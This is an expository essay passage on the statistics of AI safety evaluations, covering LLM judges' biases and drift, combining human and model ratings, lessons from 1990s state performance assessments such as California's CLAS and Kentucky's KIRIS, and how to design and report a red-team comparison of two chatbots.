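Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit covered newer models and more essays. He set his hypotheses in advance, then had 12 judges score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays, each already scored by two trained raters.

The judges differed widely in severity. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below. Yet all 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, from .47 to .56, so a developer could not infer a judge's severity from its correlation.

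The English essays gave a firmer comparison than the Brazilian ones, whose scores came from essay-correction websites that don't identify their raters. The two trained raters' averages on the English essays differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. In one set of English essays, Sunkavalli took one trained rater's scores as the standard for passing. Of all the essays in that set, 66% met this standard but failed with the typical judge, compared with 4% for the other trained rater.

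Song and colleagues' models may have differed less in severity than Sunkavalli's judges because they had seen sample answers at several score levels, much as Vermont's raters did in their calibration sessions. Sunkavalli's judges worked from a written rubric.

His results on halo, the spread of one impression across several scores, are less clear. He first compared model judges' scores on the Portuguese essays with people's scores on the English ones, and the judges seemed to show at least as much halo as people. He then had the judges score the same English essays on the same features as the people, and none showed more halo than the worse of the two human raters. He ran the second comparison only after seeing the first result, and he considers the question open. In a small test, asking for each score in a separate call roughly halved the halo.

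Judges can also change abruptly when a developer updates the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 had, while one of Amazon's Nova models scored them 125 points higher than its predecessor. All five version changes shifted severity by more than chance would explain. If the chatbot company upgrades its judge between two releases, the chatbot's measured failure rate could change even if the chatbot behaves as before. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have revealed four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays.

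### Proposals for safety research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, which even specialists find hard to judge. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four of them read each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the other pair's preferences only 53% of the time, close to chance. After discussion, the figure was 49%, and it reached 68% only when the researcher also reported strong confidence. Some disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal, but more came from different expectations about what would work or different views of what mattered.

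The final test kept 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, give or take about 10 percentage points. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so 77% of the time.

Often nobody outside the first researcher's pair had read both proposals, so each proposal's score was drawn at random from the two people in the other pair. For the 50 of the 92 comparisons where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure is 83%. Either figure is a fair standard for the model, because each compares people and models with the same researcher's choice. But both figures describe the clearest cases, and researchers agreed less on proposals in general, as the 53% shows. The test also can't show whether the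 preferred proposals would have led to better research.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 comparisons between proposals for different research questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 between proposals for the same question. In those 18, the models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite the rubric's instruction not to focus on that. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on these comparisons by 17 points.

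### Why copies of a judge are not independent

Running a weak judge several times and taking a majority vote reduces random errors. If each run has a random 10% chance of wrongly flagging an ordinary refusal, a majority vote of five runs will be wrong only about 1% of the time.

But suppose the judge mistakes a particular sympathetic refusal for help in 70% of runs. A majority vote of five runs will make the same mistake 84% of the time, and a vote of nine 90% of the time. Averaging the runs' scores wouldn't help either, because the average would approach the judge's usual score for that reply, which is too high.

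Sunkavalli found the same pattern. Nine of the 12 judges needed only one run to reach a consistency of .80 across repeat runs, and the other three needed two. Yet on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge agreed less with the human scores than the two trained raters agreed with each other.

Using different models helps if they make different mistakes, but they may have learned the same ones from similar training data. On the English essays, all 11 model judges gave lower scores on average than the trained raters in every set. Averaging their scores would have left the results about 19% of the scale too low.

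The design-effect formula for related prompts also applies to judges. If nine judges' errors correlate at .6, they provide as much information as about 1.6 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this above 1.7.

Adding a model to a panel can make the panel less reliable. For the email replies in Song and colleagues' study, one person and one model were more reliable than one person and two models. The second model reduced the person's share of the average from a half to a third. For both kinds of writing, one person and two models were more reliable than three models.

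### Correcting a large sample with a small one

A company doesn't have to choose between a few careful human ratings and thousands of doubtful model ratings. Stanford AIMS Lab explains how to combine them through prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The judge scores everything, a person also scores a random sample, and the average difference between them corrects the judge's total:

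corrected rate = judge's rate on all transcripts + average of (person's verdict − judge's verdict) on the sample

A verdict is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Suppose the judge reads 4,000 transcripts and flags 800, or 20%, as failures. A person reads a random 200 of the transcripts, of which the judge flagged 40. The person passes 10 of those 40 and flags 2 that the judge had passed. The person's verdict minus the judge's averages (2 − 10)/200, or −4 percentage points, so the corrected failure rate is 16%.

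With N transcripts in all and n in the sample, the standard error is:

√[variance of the judge's verdicts/N + variance of the differences/n]

| Estimate | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 4,000 transcripts | 20% | 18.8% to 21.2% |
| Person alone, 200 transcripts | 16% | 10.9% to 21.1% |
| Judge corrected by the person | 16% | 12.4% to 19.6% |

The judge's own interval is narrow, but it excludes 16%. The corrected interval is as narrow as one from about 400 human ratings, so adding the judge improved precision about as much as doubling the number of human ratings would have. The gain depends on how often the judge and the person agree. If they disagreed much more often, the company would get a more precise answer by using the human ratings alone.

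The sample has to be random, because the correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in the sample as in the other transcripts. A company might prefer to send people the hard cases, such as those where two judges disagree. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) tested models on riddles from several cultures. In 27% of the cases where the judges disagreed, two people also disagreed about whether the answer was correct, compared with about 3% of the other cases.

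Suppose the two judges disagree on 400 of the company's transcripts, and these contain half of the first judge's mistakes: 100 false alarms and 20 missed failures. A person who reads 200 of the 400 will find about 50 false alarms and 10 missed failures. The formula would then subtract 20 points from the first judge's estimate of 20%, giving the chatbot a failure rate of zero. The company can still read a larger share of the transcripts the judges disagree on than of those they agree on if it samples at random within each group, corrects the estimate for each group separately, and weights the results by group size.

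The corrected rate also reflects the standards of whoever rated the sample. If Ruth rates it, the company gets an estimate of what Ruth would have reported after reading all 4,000 transcripts. A panel like Narayanan's crowdworkers could produce a very different estimate.

Correcting the average also doesn't correct individual verdicts. Sunkavalli used 100 human-rated essays to adjust one harsh judge's scores. With a pass mark of 600, the adjustment cut the share of all essays wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. In the chatbot example, an engineer reviewing the judge's 800 flagged transcripts should expect about 200 false alarms.

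## How to design a defensible evaluation

People often have a reason to dispute an evaluation's result, whether humans or models did the rating. A developer may think its model got an unusually persistent tester, while a critic may think the developer chose easy goals. An evaluation is defensible if its stated uncertainty covers its claim and an informed opponent can inspect how the evaluators reached their judgment, even if that opponent still disagrees with the result.

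Several American states had to defend performance assessments in public during the 1990s, and most eventually abandoned them. California and Kentucky are the best-known cases.

### California's CLAS

A 1991 law created the California Learning Assessment System, or CLAS, and about a million pupils took its first tests in spring 1993. They answered multiple-choice and short-answer questions, wrote essays, solved problems and did laboratory experiments.

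California's education department kept the tests secret, partly to avoid the expense of writing new questions, and rumours spread that the tests pried into families' beliefs. Kirst and Mazzeo (1996), in *The Rise, Fall, and Rise of State Assessment in California 1993-96*, point out that the designers had involved none of the test's likely critics, such as religious conservatives. When the department displayed the 1993 questions in July 1994, many parents found them less objectionable than they had feared. By then, two school boards had refused to give the 1994 tests and a conservative foundation had sued on behalf of parents.

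The published uncertainty was also wrong. Lee Cronbach led a panel of experts that reviewed the statistics, and Cronbach, in *A Valedictory*, described what it found. CLAS told each school what percentage of its pupils had reached each of six levels. In his example, 54% of the 109 pupils scored at one school were at level 3, with a standard error of 4.8 percentage points:

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 109) ≈ 0.048

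This formula accounts only for the error from scoring a sample of pupils. Different tasks or raters would also have changed the 54%, so the real error was larger. Newspapers received the results without standard errors. The programme's pilot studies had produced tables of scoring errors that should have been a warning, but staff had filed them without interpreting them.

To save money, the department had scored only some of each school's papers. Cronbach's panel accepted the idea of sampling but found it had been done badly, and judged the 1993 school scores too unreliable. *Performance Assessment 2.0* (Wei, Pecheone and Wilczak, 2014), a study of nine performance assessment programmes, adds that the department had known it couldn't afford to score every paper and hadn't told the public.

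In September 1994, Governor Pete Wilson vetoed the bill to renew CLAS. He had earlier complained about the sampling and the content, but his main objection was now that pupils would get no individual scores. Olson (1994) reports in *Fate of Calif. Testing Unclear After Wilson’s Veto* that pupils would have had to wait until at least 1999 for these scores. Cronbach's panel had concluded that the performance tasks weren't yet reliable enough to provide them.

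The politicians who created CLAS wanted different things from it. Wilson wanted a score for every pupil, State Senator Gary Hart wanted to hold schools accountable, and the state superintendent, Bill Honig, wanted performance tasks tied to the curriculum. The 1991 law included all these aims. Better sampling in 1993 would have helped Hart, but it wouldn't have met Wilson's objection.

### Kentucky's KIRIS

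Kentucky first gave the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS) tests in 1992. The state used essays, hands-on tasks and portfolios to judge schools, and tied money to the results. In 1995 it distributed $26 million to teachers in schools that had met their targets.

That year, a panel of five experts commissioned by the legislature concluded that KIRIS wasn't reliable enough for deciding which schools should get rewards or penalties, and that scores had risen without matching gains on other tests. *Ky. Student Assessments Called ‘Seriously Flawed’* (Harp, 1995) reports that Thomas Boysen, the state's education commissioner, replied that experts of this calibre should be able to say how large the flaw was. His request was reasonable, because the size of an error determines which uses of a score are still justified. But the state had been paying out rewards, so it was responsible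 for supplying that figure first.

Other problems had little to do with sampling error. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reports that Kentucky had investigated more than 125 schools for alleged cheating since 1993 and changed the scores of about 50. It had also fired its testing contractor over a data-processing error. Teachers tended to give portfolios higher scores than independent raters did.

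Kentucky stopped counting the hands-on "performance events" in KIRIS, and the press blamed poor reliability. The contractor disputed this in a letter to the campaign group FairTest, and a state official supported the contractor's account. FairTest's *Equating Was Real Problem With Kentucky Performance Events* explains that the events were memorable enough for pupils to describe to each other, so the state needed new ones every year. Kentucky checked whether the new events were as hard as the old ones by trying them on pupils in other states' school districts. Those districts eventually declined to continue because the tryouts took too much time, and Kentucky couldn't afford to pay others.

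A red team has the same problem if a developer might train a model on last year's scenarios. Unlike Kentucky, the team can solve it by running last year's model on the new scenarios, as long as the developer has kept that version available, and seeing whether the model scores as it did before.

Kentucky replaced KIRIS in 1998. *Ky. Bids KIRIS Farewell, Ushers In New Test* (White, 1998) reports that the new law required individual scores and a section that allowed national comparisons. One critic, Senator Gex Williams, feared that the new test would be much like KIRIS under another name. Kentucky kept the writing portfolio until 2009, although Wei and colleagues consider portfolios the technically weakest part of KIRIS.

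### Reliability, cost and politics

The National Academies' *Innovative Assessment*, a 2010 workshop summary, attributes the states' retreat from performance assessment mainly to politics and budgets. Wei and colleagues give more weight to technical quality, which they found generally insufficient for the tests' intended purposes. These accounts are compatible because politicians kept changing those purposes.

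Maryland's programme, which ran from 1991 to 2002, is the clearest example. It consisted entirely of performance tasks and met reasonable standards of reliability and validity. To cover more of the curriculum, Maryland gave different tasks to different pupils in the same school. This worked for judging schools, but it couldn't produce comparable scores for individual pupils. When the federal No Child Left Behind Act required a score for every pupil, Maryland replaced the programme with a more traditional test.

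Connecticut's tests began in 1985 and were still in use in 2014. They combined essays and other open-ended questions with multiple choice, and gave individual scores from the start. The state also had steady political leadership and relatively few pupils to test. But it dropped its hands-on science tasks in 2007 to meet federal requirements.

Poor reliability probably harmed these assessments mainly by giving opponents evidence against them. WestEd's *High-stakes and Assessment Innovation* describes policymakers becoming wary as technical experts published negative reviews of ambitious state tests. In Kentucky, an early finding that raters disagreed about portfolios continued to cause mistrust after agreement had improved. Other technical experts supported such tests. According to FairTest's *Kentucky's Assessment Program*, a reviewer named Nitko wanted the state to strengthen KIRIS and collect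 more evidence of its reliability.

The cost is harder to establish. White put the cost of administering KIRIS at more than $100 million over four years, while Lawrence Picus, cited by the Hoover Institution, estimated $120 million to $254 million for 1995–96 alone. The two figures must include different expenses. Lack of money also made the measurement worse, because California scored fewer papers and Kentucky went without its tryouts.

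No source establishes how much each of the three causes contributed. But in California, Kentucky and Maryland, politicians wanted scores for individual students from programmes designed mainly to judge schools, and a few long tasks can't easily provide them. An AI company could make the same mistake by designing an evaluation to compare two models overall and then using it to rank them on fraud.

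### The examinations that lasted

Advanced Placement examinations have kept their essays for decades, and bar examinations still include them. There is less evidence about why these tests lasted than about why the state programmes ended. Wei and colleagues cite the strong brand of the College Board, which runs Advanced Placement, as a sign that people accept scoring by hand. People also choose to take these examinations for college credit or a professional licence, which is an advantage no evaluator can copy.

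Medicine has some of the most realistic examinations. In the eight-hour clinical part of the US medical licensing examination, candidates questioned and examined people trained to present a standard set of symptoms. Laura Hamilton, who reviewed it for the National Academies' workshop, thought it might come closer to real conditions than any other examination, but noted problems with task sampling and rater agreement. The licensing bodies suspended the clinical part during the COVID-19 pandemic and ended it in 2021, although medical schools still use similar station examinations.

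A test can stay in use even if its reliability is low. The National Board for Professional Teaching Standards certified experienced teachers partly through portfolios and recorded lessons, which could take a candidate 400 hours. The assessment's reliability was relatively low because it had few tasks, but reviewers thought it captured important parts of teaching.

The practices of established examinations are worth copying mainly because measurement research supports them. Examiners publish a plan of the content so that people can object to it before the test. They use many short tasks, such as the series of patients in a station examination, because performance varies widely from case to case. They train raters on sample work and keep checking the raters' scoring. Someone must be responsible for acting on those checks, as California's unread tables show.

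For important decisions, two raters score the work independently and a third settles large differences, as in Pittsburgh. Some long-running examinations do not score all work twice, and a second rating may be a poor use of money if raters already agree. Careful examiners report scores for individuals or schools only when they can measure them well enough. Cronbach's panel applied this rule when it advised California against reporting individual scores but was cautiously optimistic about school scores for 1994.

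### Exploration and confirmation

A published plan contains only what its writers thought of, so red-teamers can object that standardization keeps them from finding unexpected problems. A company should therefore probe freely first and measure afterwards.

In the exploratory phase, testers can follow any lead, share discoveries and stop when they like. The company reports the failures they find, with transcripts, but does not report a failure rate. Before the confirmatory phase, the company fixes the scenarios, scoring and analysis. It then uses testers who took no part in the exploration.

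The company should not reuse the scenarios that worked best in the first phase, because they would bias the test against the chatbot that failed them. Suppose there are 200 possible scenarios, and chatbots A and B each fail on 20 of them. If their weaknesses are unrelated, they will have about two failures in common. The chatbots are equally safe, but on a test built from the 20 scenarios that A failed, A would fail 100% of the time and B about 10%. The company should use the exploration to decide which kinds of request belong in the plan, then have people who don't know which model failed write new scenarios of each kind.

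In the confirmatory phase, a scenario can fix the goal, the time limit and the maximum number of messages but still leave the wording to the tester. If a tester notices something outside the plan, the company can report it separately and add it to the next plan, but can't include it in the failure rate because nobody looked for it systematically.

Under this arrangement, the company pays for two rounds of testing, and the confirmatory rate does not cover kinds of attack that the explorers missed. The rate also goes out of date as attackers invent new methods, so the company needs to repeat both phases.

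### The pilot

The chatbot company now wants to compare its current chatbot, A, with a new version, B. After exploring both, it publishes a plan with eight kinds of request, including requests for private messages and help with fraud. Raters will score each conversation on the 0-to-3 harm scale, and the company will compare the two chatbots' average scores.

A defensible evaluation starts with a small pilot in which four testers each try ten scenarios on both models and three raters score every conversation, for a total of 80 conversations and 240 ratings. DeStefano and Hanson did similar planning for the New Standards Project. They used pilot tasks scored in a crossed design to project how much error there would be with other numbers of tasks and raters.

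Suppose the pilot gives these variance components for a model's mean score:

| Source | Variance component |
|---|---|
| Scenario | .50 |
| Tester | .10 |
| Rater | .02 |
| Residual | .40 |

Because the company is comparing models, each component includes only variation that affects the models differently. The .50, for example, is the variation from scenarios that are harder for one model than for the other.

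The company first considers a fully crossed design, in which 8 testers try 40 scenarios on each model and 2 raters score everything. The error variance of one model's mean is:

.50/40 + .10/8 + .02/2 + .40/(40 × 8 × 2) = .0356

The difference between two means has twice this variance, so its 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(2 × .0356) ≈ 0.52 points

The rater component is the smallest of the four, but because the company divides it by only 2, it contributes .0100 of the .0356, almost as much as the scenarios' .0125. The company divides the residual by 640, so it contributes almost nothing.

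To compare the time required, suppose a scenario takes two hours to write, a conversation takes 20 minutes and a rating takes five minutes. The counts and hours in the table cover both models.

| Design | Error variance of one mean | 95% margin | Conversations | Ratings | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 scenarios, 8 testers, 2 raters | .0356 | 0.52 | 640 | 1,280 | 400 |
| Double the scenarios | .50/80 + .10/8 + .02/2 + .40/1,280 = .0291 | 0.47 | 1,280 | 2,560 | 800 |
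| Double the raters | .50/40 + .10/8 + .02/4 + .40/1,280 = .0303 | 0.48 | 640 | 2,560 | 507 |
| Double the testers and raters | .50/40 + .10/16 + .02/4 + .40/2,560 = .0239 | 0.43 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 933 |

Doubling the scenarios doubles the hours required and narrows the margin by only 0.05 points. Doubling the raters narrows it nearly as much but adds about a quarter more hours, since it needs no new conversations. Doubling both testers and raters gives the narrowest margin but takes the most hours.

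### Sharing out the scenarios

All four designs waste effort by having every tester try every scenario, which mostly reduces the already tiny residual. The company could instead write 80 scenarios and give five to each of 16 testers, who would try them on both models. Four raters would score every conversation.

With one conversation per scenario and model, the residual matters more. Some of it comes from the conversation itself, such as an unlucky reply, and extra raters can't average that out. The cautious assumption is that all of it does, so the company divides .40 by 80 conversations:

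.50/80 + .10/16 + .02/4 + .40/80 = .0225

The margin is about 0.42 points. This design needs only 160 conversations and 640 ratings, or about 267 hours in all. Training the eight extra testers and two extra raters for a day each would add about 80 hours, but the design would still take fewer hours than the first one.

The drawback is that each scenario has only one tester, which is Brennan's problem of one. That is acceptable when the company wants to compare averages. To check the pilot's estimates, the company could also give eight of the scenarios to a second tester, which would add 16 conversations.

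It needs that check because the pilot had only four testers and two models, so the true tester component could easily be several times larger or smaller than .10. If it were .30, the margin would be 0.68 for the first design and 0.52 for the shared one. The company should recalculate the margin from the main study's data. These calculations also treat the components as known, so an interval that allowed for their uncertainty would be wider.

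A tester who has already tried a scenario on chatbot A will be better prepared for B, so each chatbot should go first half the time. The company also hides the chatbots' names from testers and raters.

If the four raters' scores fall on both sides of the failure mark, which lies between 1 and 2, an adjudicator reads the conversation and the raters' reasons. The company uses the adjudicator's verdict to decide what to fix, but keeps the original scores to estimate error. Replacing them with agreed scores would hide the raters' disagreement.

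Wei and colleagues estimate that a new state assessment may take up to five years from first design to full use, whereas California went from passing a law to testing statewide in two years. An AI company can't wait five years between models, but it can reuse its plan, trained raters and variance estimates from one release to the next, as long as it checks that the estimates still hold.

### The result

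Suppose A averages 0.9 on the harm scale and B averages 0.4, and the recalculated margin is still 0.42. The company can report that B's replies were 0.5 points less harmful on scenarios of these kinds, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.9.

It can't make the same claim about fraud. Only ten of the 80 scenarios concern fraud, and if ten different testers tried them, the error variance of one model's mean is:

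.50/10 + .10/10 + .02/4 + .40/10 = .105

The margin of error is 0.90 points, so a difference of 0.5 on fraud could easily be due to chance. The company should publish the overall comparison but withhold any ranking by type of request, much as Cronbach's panel would have withheld individual pupils' scores. A customer who cares mainly about fraud needs a separate test with many more fraud scenarios.

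An average can hide a serious failure, so if B gave complete instructions for fraud in one conversation, the company should report that transcript separately.

### What NIST asks for

In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published statistical guidance for AI benchmarks, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026). According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, evaluators should state whether they report benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, choose a statistical model explicitly, and disclose its assumptions. Two AI models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

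It demonstrates the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates how hard each question is and how consistently a language model answers it. For example, a group of language models averaged about 83% on both a set of problems about tables and a set about logical fallacies. Their results were more consistent on each table problem, but the table problems varied more in difficulty. An evaluator would therefore gain relatively more from adding questions to the table set and from adding runs to the fallacy set.

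The guidance covers benchmarks with answer keys, so it includes no model terms for testers or raters. The statistical method allows such terms, and a company could fit a model with them to the chatbot comparison. The company would then have the same problem as the pilot, where too few testers and raters made the estimates uncertain.

NIST has also drafted AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for running benchmarks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) outlines the draft's three stages: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, then analysing and reporting the results. This order would also suit a red team, but the draft is about automated tests.

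NIST's ARIA programme comes closer to open-ended evaluation because it combines model testing with red teaming and field tests, in which people use a system in realistic conditions. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* quotes NIST's Mark Przybocki on how valuable human testers are for revealing effects "not known ahead of time", which an exploratory phase is meant to find. After ARIA's first pilot, NIST was still working out how to carry measurement uncertainty through to the final scores. Evaluators who need a margin for a human-judged comparison therefore have to take the statistics from one part of NIST's work and the human testing from another.

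### What the report must disclose

An opponent needs enough detail to find a weakness in the evaluation, or to repeat it. The right-hand column fills in the invented comparison.

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim and the scenarios it covers | Average harm over the plan's eight kinds of request, in English |
| The systems | Exact versions, dates, settings and filters |
| The source of the scenarios | Three writers who didn't know which model had failed during exploration |
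| The testers | Sixteen people, with their experience, instructions and limits on time and messages |
| The raters | Four people, with their training, the rubric, and their agreement on conversations that at least one of them flagged |
| Adjudication | The rule for using it, and how many verdicts it changed |
| Missing data | Conversations lost or excluded, and why |
| Uncertainty | The variance components, the formula and the 0.42-point margin |
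| Changes | Every departure from the plan, with its date |
| Other findings | Failures from the exploratory phase, kept out of the averages |

The company should also name the sources of error that its margin leaves out. Three people wrote all 80 scenarios, for instance, and if they think alike, the scenarios may be less varied than the calculation assumes. The margin doesn't cover other languages or later versions of the chatbot either.

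If a language model does any of the rating, the company must disclose its version, because changing the judge can change the measured failure rate. Sachdeva and Boudol found that, across 33 models, more capable models tended to have a higher threshold for rating a comment as hateful, with a correlation of .52.

Publishing every scenario isn't always wise, because those about weapons may be dangerous to release and developers could train on any that are public. California kept its tests secret for a similar reason and lost public trust. Kentucky invited adults to read its tests after signing a confidentiality agreement, and its leaders met opponents in person. Wei and colleagues think this helped the leaders calm the argument over content. The chatbot company could publish its plan, rubric and a few sample scenarios, then let outside reviewers, including some of its critics, read the rest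 under a confidentiality agreement.
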